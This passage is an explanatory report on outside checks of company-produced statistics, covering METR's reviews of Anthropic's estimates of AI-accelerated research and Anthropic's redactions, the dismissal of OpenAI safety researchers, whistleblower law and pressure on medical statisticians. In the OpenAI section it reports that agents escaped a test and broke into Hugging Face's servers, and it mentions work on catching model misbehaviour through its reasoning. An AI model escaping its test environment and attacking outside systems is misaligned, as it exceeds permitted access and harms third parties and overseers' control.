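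Raw data also would not have given the academics any say in which features Meta was willing to test. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, contrast this with research on food and drugs, whose ingredients researchers can study without the manufacturer's help. They argue that registering a plan protects only part of the research, because a company may already have influenced the question or the data.

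The study also had limits unrelated to Meta's control. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized experiments on individuals are poorly suited to studying society-wide outcomes such as polarization. If Facebook has changed how politicians campaign and what newspapers print, people who leave it for six weeks are still affected by those changes.

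Researchers can sometimes run experiments without partnering with the company. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) discusses one in which changing the position of hostile partisan posts in users' feeds did alter affective polarization. But a platform can still obstruct outsiders who collect their own data. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of a New York University team that was using a browser extension to collect political advertisements, for what it called unauthorized scraping.

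## Anthropic's rate of AI progress as measured by Anthropic and by METR

Meta's academic partners had the final say on what they published but could not handle users' records themselves. By contrast, when METR examined Anthropic in 2026, it studied a large amount of internal data, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report.

METR wanted to know how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. If a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and can help even more, which leaves less time to check that each model is safe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

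Anthropic has also tied safety commitments to its rate of AI progress. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the company's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. An estimate of 2.1 times therefore has consequences that an estimate of 1.9 times does not, even though nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell the two apart.

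### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model already scored close to the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that no participant believed it could.

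Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of what happened afterwards. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a "no" because it judged that the person had clearly been answering something else. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

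One miscounted answer does not change the result much. A bigger problem was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees had to choose it whether they thought the chance was 45% or 0.1%, so even if all of them had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

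The follow-up was reasonable, but it could correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose a company surveys 100 employees, 20 of whom believe a model meets the threshold, and 10% of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count is then 18 + 8 = 26. If the company contacts only those 26, it finds the eight who said "yes" by mistake but not the two who said "no" by mistake, and reports 18. That is closer to the true count of 20 than 26 was, but the remaining error makes the model look less capable. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

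The wording could also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use the answers to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems. If 16 people drawn at random from a large staff all say "no", as many as 17% of the staff could still disagree (at 95% confidence).

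METR also thought that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation of research. Progress could speed up enormously even if people still decided what to study, with AI doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analyzing the results. This objection moved the debate from whether a model could replace a researcher to how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6 and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. When assessing its next model before release, Anthropic could not count on evidence from public use.

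METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft of the review on April 14, then published the review on May 8. It released two versions, one covering the report as Anthropic had written it and one accounting for the corrections Anthropic was expected to make. This was a good decision because a single review of the corrected report would have hidden the miscount. Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto the whole review, but it removed nothing. METR said it wanted to eliminate the general veto in future.

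### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the company's public position that AI had sped up its own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

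Anthropic had given a less confident account in a private version, which METR was allowed to read. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

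Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was even lower. But if the best estimate is just under a threshold and very uncertain, the chance of having crossed it may not be far below 50%. Someone who read only the public version would have guessed the chance was much smaller. The omission also favored the company, since crossing the threshold would have brought new obligations.

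In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

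Without METR, readers could not have known that the private version expressed less confidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a larger project. Its review appeared 12 weeks after the report, a long delay in a dispute about how fast AI is progressing.

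### METR's measurement

In that larger project, METR made its own estimate of the acceleration. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which is funded by donations, took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

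Its main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one scale, so that one can compare models that took different tests. In Epoch's method, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

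1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit more capable should score 73%. Near the top of the scale, a one-unit improvement raises the score only from 95% to 98%. Easy benchmarks therefore provide little information about the strongest models, and the index depends on having enough hard ones.

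METR then found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying this meant Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

This estimate is a ratio, so an error in the earlier rate matters as much as an error in the later one. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, which gives an acceleration of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the acceleration is only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look too impressive by comparison. Or Anthropic may tune its models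 to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with rivals may be misleading.

The estimate also depends on whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, an analyst would measure a 1.9-fold acceleration that year, but the next year's gain would be back to 10. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

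The best evidence that the acceleration has lasted comes from three recent unreleased models, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Only Anthropic could supply their scores. Anthropic finished training the models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR repeated the analysis with other defensible methods and got accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. An acceleration of 1.1 would hardly be worth reporting, while 2.9 would be far above the company's threshold. As in the hypothetical test with six possible rates, the choice of method adds uncertainty that the sampling interval leaves out. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most of the staff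 on the project shared this view, though some disagreed.

The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. Some data from other companies support this caution. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI can complete in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends had predicted. Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic because it had not released such detailed data. But METR also noted that AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact, so the index could also understate the acceleration.

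### Why the estimates range from 1.1 to 12

Several other estimates were in circulation by November, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Speed-up given in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 1.7 times | Acceleration given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of AECI since October 2025 compared with before, including new unreleased models | METR |
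| 1.4 times | The same comparison, including models from all developers | METR |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range across alternative methods of analysis | METR |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Overall judgment on well-specified tasks | METR |
| About 12 times | Employees' estimates of their own productivity with AI | Anthropic staff |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had scores for newer models that were not yet public, which explains the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Neither estimate is wrong, and the gap is small compared with METR's interval.

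The estimate of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

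Even if the employees were right, a much smaller overall acceleration would be unsurprising. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose that half of a project's time goes on work by employees and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the employees 12 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or 1.85, times as fast. With employees six times as fast, the result is 1.71. Doubling their productivity from six to 12 would therefore raise the overall speed by only 8%, and no amount of further help with their half of the work could make the project more than twice as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa, who was giving a personal opinion that some colleagues rejected, similarly argued that a large rise in Anthropic's output of code need not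 speed up its research by nearly as much.

The employees may also have been wrong. METR (2026) had warned in February that developers' estimates of their own speed-up could be quite unreliable. Controlled experiments would be better, but METR found them harder to run as more people adopted AI, because the developers and tasks missing from its experiment may have been the ones AI helped most. In May METR (2026) tried a survey that was larger and more detailed than Anthropic's surveys. It asked about the value of people's work as well as their use of AI.

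Anthropic also measures how much of the work AI does, as opposed to how fast the work goes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, by August Claude could complete most of the task from a general instruction, with human oversight, in 26% of the measured research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with most of the rest, so the true speed-up could be greater, but the 26% figure isn't enough to calculate it.

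METR's estimate of about two times compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, so it includes acceleration from all causes, not just AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible early causes that could not easily explain why the acceleration lasted.

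If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new one is 2, AI's 80% share of the increase is 0.8. Without it, the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true figure would be higher if AI had already been helping before October 2025. So a company could truthfully say that its rate of progress had doubled but that AI had not yet doubled it. The exact wording of a threshold therefore matters, and the 80% guess matters nearly as much as the estimate that progress doubled.

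### The evidence readers cannot see

METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented. It received measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the acceleration, data on staffing and AI use, the employee polls and the private risk report. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic's staff therefore produced most of the evidence and some of the analysis that METR was checking.

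This would be a serious weakness if Anthropic had left out unfavorable results or made an honest mistake in its benchmark scores. METR's report contains a hint of the danger. Its researchers found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but they had little confidence in that conclusion because their understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as they received more detailed information. The academics who studied Facebook had a similar difficulty when they did not know what data to ask for.

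It is unclear whether Anthropic would have wanted the estimate to be too high or too low. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might have liked to hear that its models were improving quickly. But a high estimate would also bring Anthropic closer to its own threshold and support critics of the August report. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. These mixed incentives make deliberate manipulation seem less likely than an unnoticed error, but METR could not rule out either without producing the scores itself.

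METR's researchers would have found a large acceleration surprising, because progress usually gets harder as a field matures, but most of them changed their minds after seeing the data. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result, though it does not prove the data were right.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This makes the assessment harder for readers to check. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that redactions had been made and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

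METR published the estimate of 1.9, its interval and the results of alternative methods, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the method. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% guess, according to Rodriguez, and thezvi reports that it also removed the analysis of possible obstacles. Both would help readers predict whether the acceleration will continue. KSL reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

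METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal for such an important question, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own team and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to fit that evidence together. Other experts, who have not had access to the redacted evidence, might therefore have reached a different conclusion from it.

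In the spring, Anthropic had the power to stop METR's review altogether but made no changes to it. In the autumn, it let METR publish a more worrying conclusion but removed most of the best evidence for that conclusion. Both times, METR disclosed what Anthropic could do and whether it had done so, and readers would have been much worse off without that disclosure. They still can't tell from a list of redactions whether METR weighed the hidden evidence correctly.

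### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the evidence was commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision and said it was still assessing the pros and cons. He also said METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his own.

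The roadmap argument is strong for some of the evidence. If a new training method explains part of the acceleration, describing it publicly could help every rival. The commercial argument is weaker from the public's point of view, because a company can make it about almost any internal fact. McCandlish's two reasons also overlap so much that no outsider can tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for profit.

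Anthropic could have other people check the evidence without publishing it. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the unredacted report under the same duty of confidentiality and say whether it agreed with the 80% guess. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, outsiders will also be able to test them and compare the results with the scores Anthropic gave METR. This check would be imperfect because the released version of a model can differ from the one the company tested, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

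McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. If that analysis includes the index scores and the dates of the models, readers could repeat the main calculation. Anthropic would find it harder to document the causes of the acceleration without revealing methods it wants to protect.

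After reading METR's report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

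## Departures and dismissals of researchers at OpenAI

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees for its assessment, because people inside a company know which records exist and which figures are unreliable. Outside evaluators and readers of a developer's own statistics therefore depend on employees who feel free to speak. Two disputes at OpenAI suggest how free employees there are to do so. In 2025, members of its economic research team left because they thought the company favoured findings that suited it. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom say they were told the reason was their contact with outside safety groups. As far as is publicly known, none of these people has accused OpenAI of ordering anyone to produce a false number.

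### The economists who left

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Landymore writes in *Closed Book* that four sources told Wired, which broke the story, that at least two members of the team had quit in frustration. Gizmodo reports that Cunningham now works at METR and that OpenAI had allegedly become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace.

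OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. His position is defensible for a company, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI held back sound findings. The blocked work is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what it would have shown or whether it was sound.

*AI Politics 13*, by Saunders, summarises a 2026 New York Times report in which anonymous sources said that Chris Lehane had killed or sidelined five research projects at OpenAI. Lehane joined the company in 2024, and Saunders calls him its lobbyist. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told the newspaper, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."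 The sources said OpenAI had a rule against releasing anything about a problem until it had a solution.

Saunders considers this a veto over what the public can debate, but concedes that nobody knows what the studies would have found and that it may be too early to make long-run forecasts about such a new technology. Outsiders can't tell whether a company dropped a study because it was weak or because it was embarrassing. OpenAI could show which by publishing a list of the studies it starts and its reasons for stopping any of them.

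In June, OpenAI invited outside economists to work with its data, offering $25,000 per project and $7,500 a month for an assistant. Its list of questions included who is not benefiting from AI and how AI changes students' career preparation. These overlap with the projects Lehane had reportedly sidelined. OpenAI (2026) promised the researchers independence in study design and analysis, but required them to coordinate publication with the company to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is much vaguer than the grounds on which Anthropic could object in its pilot with outside researchers. OpenAI also did not specify who would settle disagreements, whereas Meta's academic partners had the final say.

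### Influence without a false number

Statisticians in medicine report being asked outright to change an analysis, but an employer can also prevent unwelcome findings less directly, by deciding what people study. For example, it could avoid having to suppress a result about how ChatGPT affects career choices by not having anyone measure the effect.

Requiring managers' approval to publish can distort the record even if every published study is sound. Suppose a team completes ten studies, five that favour the company and five that don't. If managers approve all the favourable ones and two of the others, five of the seven published studies, or 71%, will favour the company. Outsiders who re-analysed the raw data from those seven would find nothing wrong, and would need to know about the other three to detect the distortion.

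The employer also controls access to usage records, so an economist who quits in protest can describe a suppressed result but can't show it to anyone. The employer can reassign researchers too. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had included an economic research group, and moved its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). There is no evidence that OpenAI did so because of the group's findings, but a team that has just lost its manager is probably less able to defend a paper that is awkward for the company.

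Pay can also deter an analyst from pressing for an unwelcome publication, even if no manager mentions it. An OpenAI job advertisement on Thrive Capital's site offers "generous equity" to a member of the economic research team, and describes the team's role as both understanding and communicating AI's economic effects. Suppose an analyst would lose $2 million in shares if dismissed, and believes that pressing for the publication raises the risk of dismissal by five percentage points. The expected cost of pressing is $100,000, not counting the effect on promotion.

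### The October dismissals

The three fired researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on keeping AI systems under human control. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known paper on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack, and Korbak was their main technical contact.

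Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how OpenAI fired three researchers. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, and the researchers published a letter of protest on October 8.

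The dismissed researchers were not all given the same reason. Korbak says he was told verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal against AI designs that hide a model's reasoning, but says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.

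Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access, which leaves it unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

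OpenAI says publicly that the dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

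The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct. Korbak's use of Signal may be both what he means by the way he communicated and part of what OpenAI means by mishandling information. They disagree mainly over whether this was misconduct by the standards OpenAI applied to everyone else. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The case that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext would be strong if the company had tolerated such messages among employees who never criticised it and weak if it had fired others for using them, but only OpenAI has the records to show which it did.

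OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipients or the policies involved, and the researchers say it never gave them a written explanation. The researchers have not published the permission Balesni describes or their full exchanges with Greenblatt. Any messages that have disappeared can't establish whether the researchers leaked secrets. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the blogger thezvi, who is critical of the company, accepts that it could have legal and practical reasons for silence even if it was right.

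The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but it is plausible, since an employee who doesn't know which conversation was the offence will avoid all of them. This fear also matters for statistics. The academics who studied Facebook missed data because nobody told them it existed, and Korbak was the sort of insider who could have told METR about such data. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, but Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

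Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by November 13, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. In November, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes far enough, a court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records, possibly including some about the dismissals.

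### What protects an individual analyst

In most American states, whistleblower laws protect private employees only if they report a breach of the law. Many of the dangers AI researchers worry about are not illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

California's SB 53, a law written for AI developers, has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees who warn of danger only if the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law's own rules, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents, and only reports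 made to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company.

Cunningham would have had no claim under SB 53, because an economist's complaint about unpublished research on jobs has nothing to do with mass casualties. The three safety researchers are closer to the people the law was meant to protect. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and might argue that he was warning them of a catastrophic risk. Korbak's conversations with METR would not be protected, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Both would also have to connect a protected warning to the dismissal, which is hard when the employer gives another reason. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who was fired in January 2026 after objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which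 she denies. Outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security based on a reasonable belief, without showing that the danger was catastrophic or illegal. According to the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors and give them six years to file a claim. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that a separate federal proposal could override state safety laws for frontier models, including California's.

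The federal act would help a researcher who reported that a particular model had escaped its monitors. A general warning that the industry might lose the ability to read its models' reasoning might not count as "specific" under the act's test. The act would not help Cunningham unless the withheld findings revealed a danger that met the test.

| What the analyst reports | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
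|---|---|---|
| A model could cause mass deaths | Covered | Covered |
| A serious danger short of a catastrophe | Usually not covered | Covered if substantial and specific |
| A materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Covered | Covered if it breaks federal law or hides a serious danger |
| A defensible statistic chosen because it flatters the company | Not covered | Not covered |
| An economic study the company will not publish | Not covered | Not covered |

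Most disputes over statistics belong in the fourth row. In the earlier hypothetical test, the rate of unsafe answers could be 1.75%, 3.2% or 8.0% depending on how the analyst treated borderline answers and failed runs. An analyst who thinks 3.2% is fairest, and whose manager publishes 1.75%, has seen no crime and perhaps no danger. A choice between two honest methods is very unlikely to count as securities fraud, though the analyst could report fraud if the company used a figure it knew to be false to sell shares. According to The Legal 500, the financial regulator has already brought charges against two investment advisers for misrepresenting their use of AI.

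Limits on non-disparagement agreements would help more in such a case, because they protect criticism whether or not it concerns danger or lawbreaking. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Sayidali and colleagues say the law had offered little protection. A former analyst who has made no such promise may say publicly that 1.75% is misleading, but a duty of confidentiality could still prevent them from revealing the 100 failed runs that make it misleading. The three fired researchers criticised OpenAI by name within days, so non-disparagement terms evidently did not silence them, and a ban on such terms would not have saved their jobs.

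According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI said it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. A hotline is of limited use to a statistician, since only a few people may know enough about a calculation to complain about it. A warning also may not change anything. According to Constantin, the House Democrats' letter says two employees complained to executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not watching its latest models closely enough during tests. The letter, citing the New York Times, adds that the executives defended fast testing as necessary to keep releases on schedule.

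In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and its research leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations. With clear rules, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, or at least which rule he had broken. To protect an analyst in a dispute over a statistic, the rules would also need to let the analyst file a dissenting calculation and show it to an outside evaluator. A company could adopt that rule without waiting for Congress, but it could also repeal it, and an employee who relied on it would have to trust the same managers who might later fire them.

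## Pressure on statisticians and independent re-analysis in medicine

Medicine has better evidence of how often people pressure the analysts who compute their numbers, which two disputes at one company can't show. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that decide whether their products sell, and researchers have long studied how this affects the results. They have surveyed statisticians about improper requests and compared thousands of company-sponsored trials with others. Medicine has also tried several ways of involving outsiders in the analysis.

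### Requests that statisticians receive

Ralph Katz, a New York epidemiologist, casually asked a statistician whether scientists ever wanted data manipulated, and the statistician answered "frequently", according to *When scientists want their data fudged and why you should care* (Crowe, 2018). Katz asked others, heard similar stories and decided to measure the problem.

Wang, Yan and Katz (2018), in *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting*, contacted 522 randomly chosen members of the American Statistical Association who worked as consulting biostatisticians, who advise medical researchers on data. Of these, 390 gave usable answers. The questionnaire described 18 improper requests and asked how often each person had received them in the past five years and how serious each one was.

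Among the requests that at least a fifth of respondents considered most severe, the most common was removing or altering records to support the researcher's hypothesis. The next three, in order of frequency, were interpreting the findings according to expectations instead of results, not reporting missing data that might bias the study, and ignoring a violated statistical assumption when accounting for it would turn a positive result negative.

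The paper's abstract gives no percentages, but *1 in 4 Statisticians Say They Were Asked to Commit Scientific Fraud* (Berezow, 2018) reports four from the paper's main table.

| Request | Share who received it in the past five years | Approximate number out of 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify the statistical significance | 3% | 12 |
| Change data to get the desired outcome | 7% | 27 |
| Remove or alter some records | 24% | 94 |
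| Underreport non-significant results | 55% | 215 |

Statisticians received few blatantly inappropriate requests from researchers, but milder ones were common. A researcher who would never ask a statistician to invent a result may still ask them to play down a disappointing one, which is harder to refuse because it doesn't require falsifying any numbers.

Katz gave the raw data to two other statisticians, who found a different denominator. Shuster and Delcher (2019) report in *A Wake-Up Call to Statistical Consultants* that the team invited 800 people, of whom 400 tried to take part and 390 gave usable answers. That would make the response rate 49%, not the 75% in the abstract. The 94 people who were asked to remove or alter records are 24% of those who answered, 18% of 522 and 12% of 800. The 12% figure is surely too low, because it assumes that nobody who didn't answer had received such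 a request. The 24% figure could be too high if people who had received such requests were more likely to answer.

Shuster and Delcher made the cautious assumption and counted only the first three requests in the table. They still estimated that more than 1,800 members of the association had received at least one of these requests in five years, and that there had been more than 3,000 episodes, about 600 a year. For comparison, the federal Office of Research Integrity received 215 new cases of possible misconduct in 2017.

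Their estimate is less conservative than it looks, because they scaled it up to all 17,400 members. The survey team excluded only 126 of the 4,000 people on its list for not working mainly in biostatistical consulting or data analysis. A random list of all members would probably have included many more statisticians from other fields, so the list seems to have consisted largely of consultants. If so, the total should be scaled to the smaller number of consultants.

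The survey also relied on respondents' memories and their guesses about clients' motives. Respondents may have misremembered how often something happened over five years, or placed an older episode within the period. Shuster and Delcher ask how a consultant could know that a client wanted records removed to support a hypothesis, since some records are simply wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate dishonest clients from those who knew too little about statistics, and that they did not ask whether the statisticians complied.

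The biostatistician Andrew Althouse told Crowe about a surgeon who pleaded for ten-year survival rates for a procedure the hospital had used for less than ten years. The surgeon eventually gave up. Althouse has never falsified data, but says that refusing a surgeon can be intimidating for a junior person. Younger respondents in the survey also reported more improper requests than older ones.

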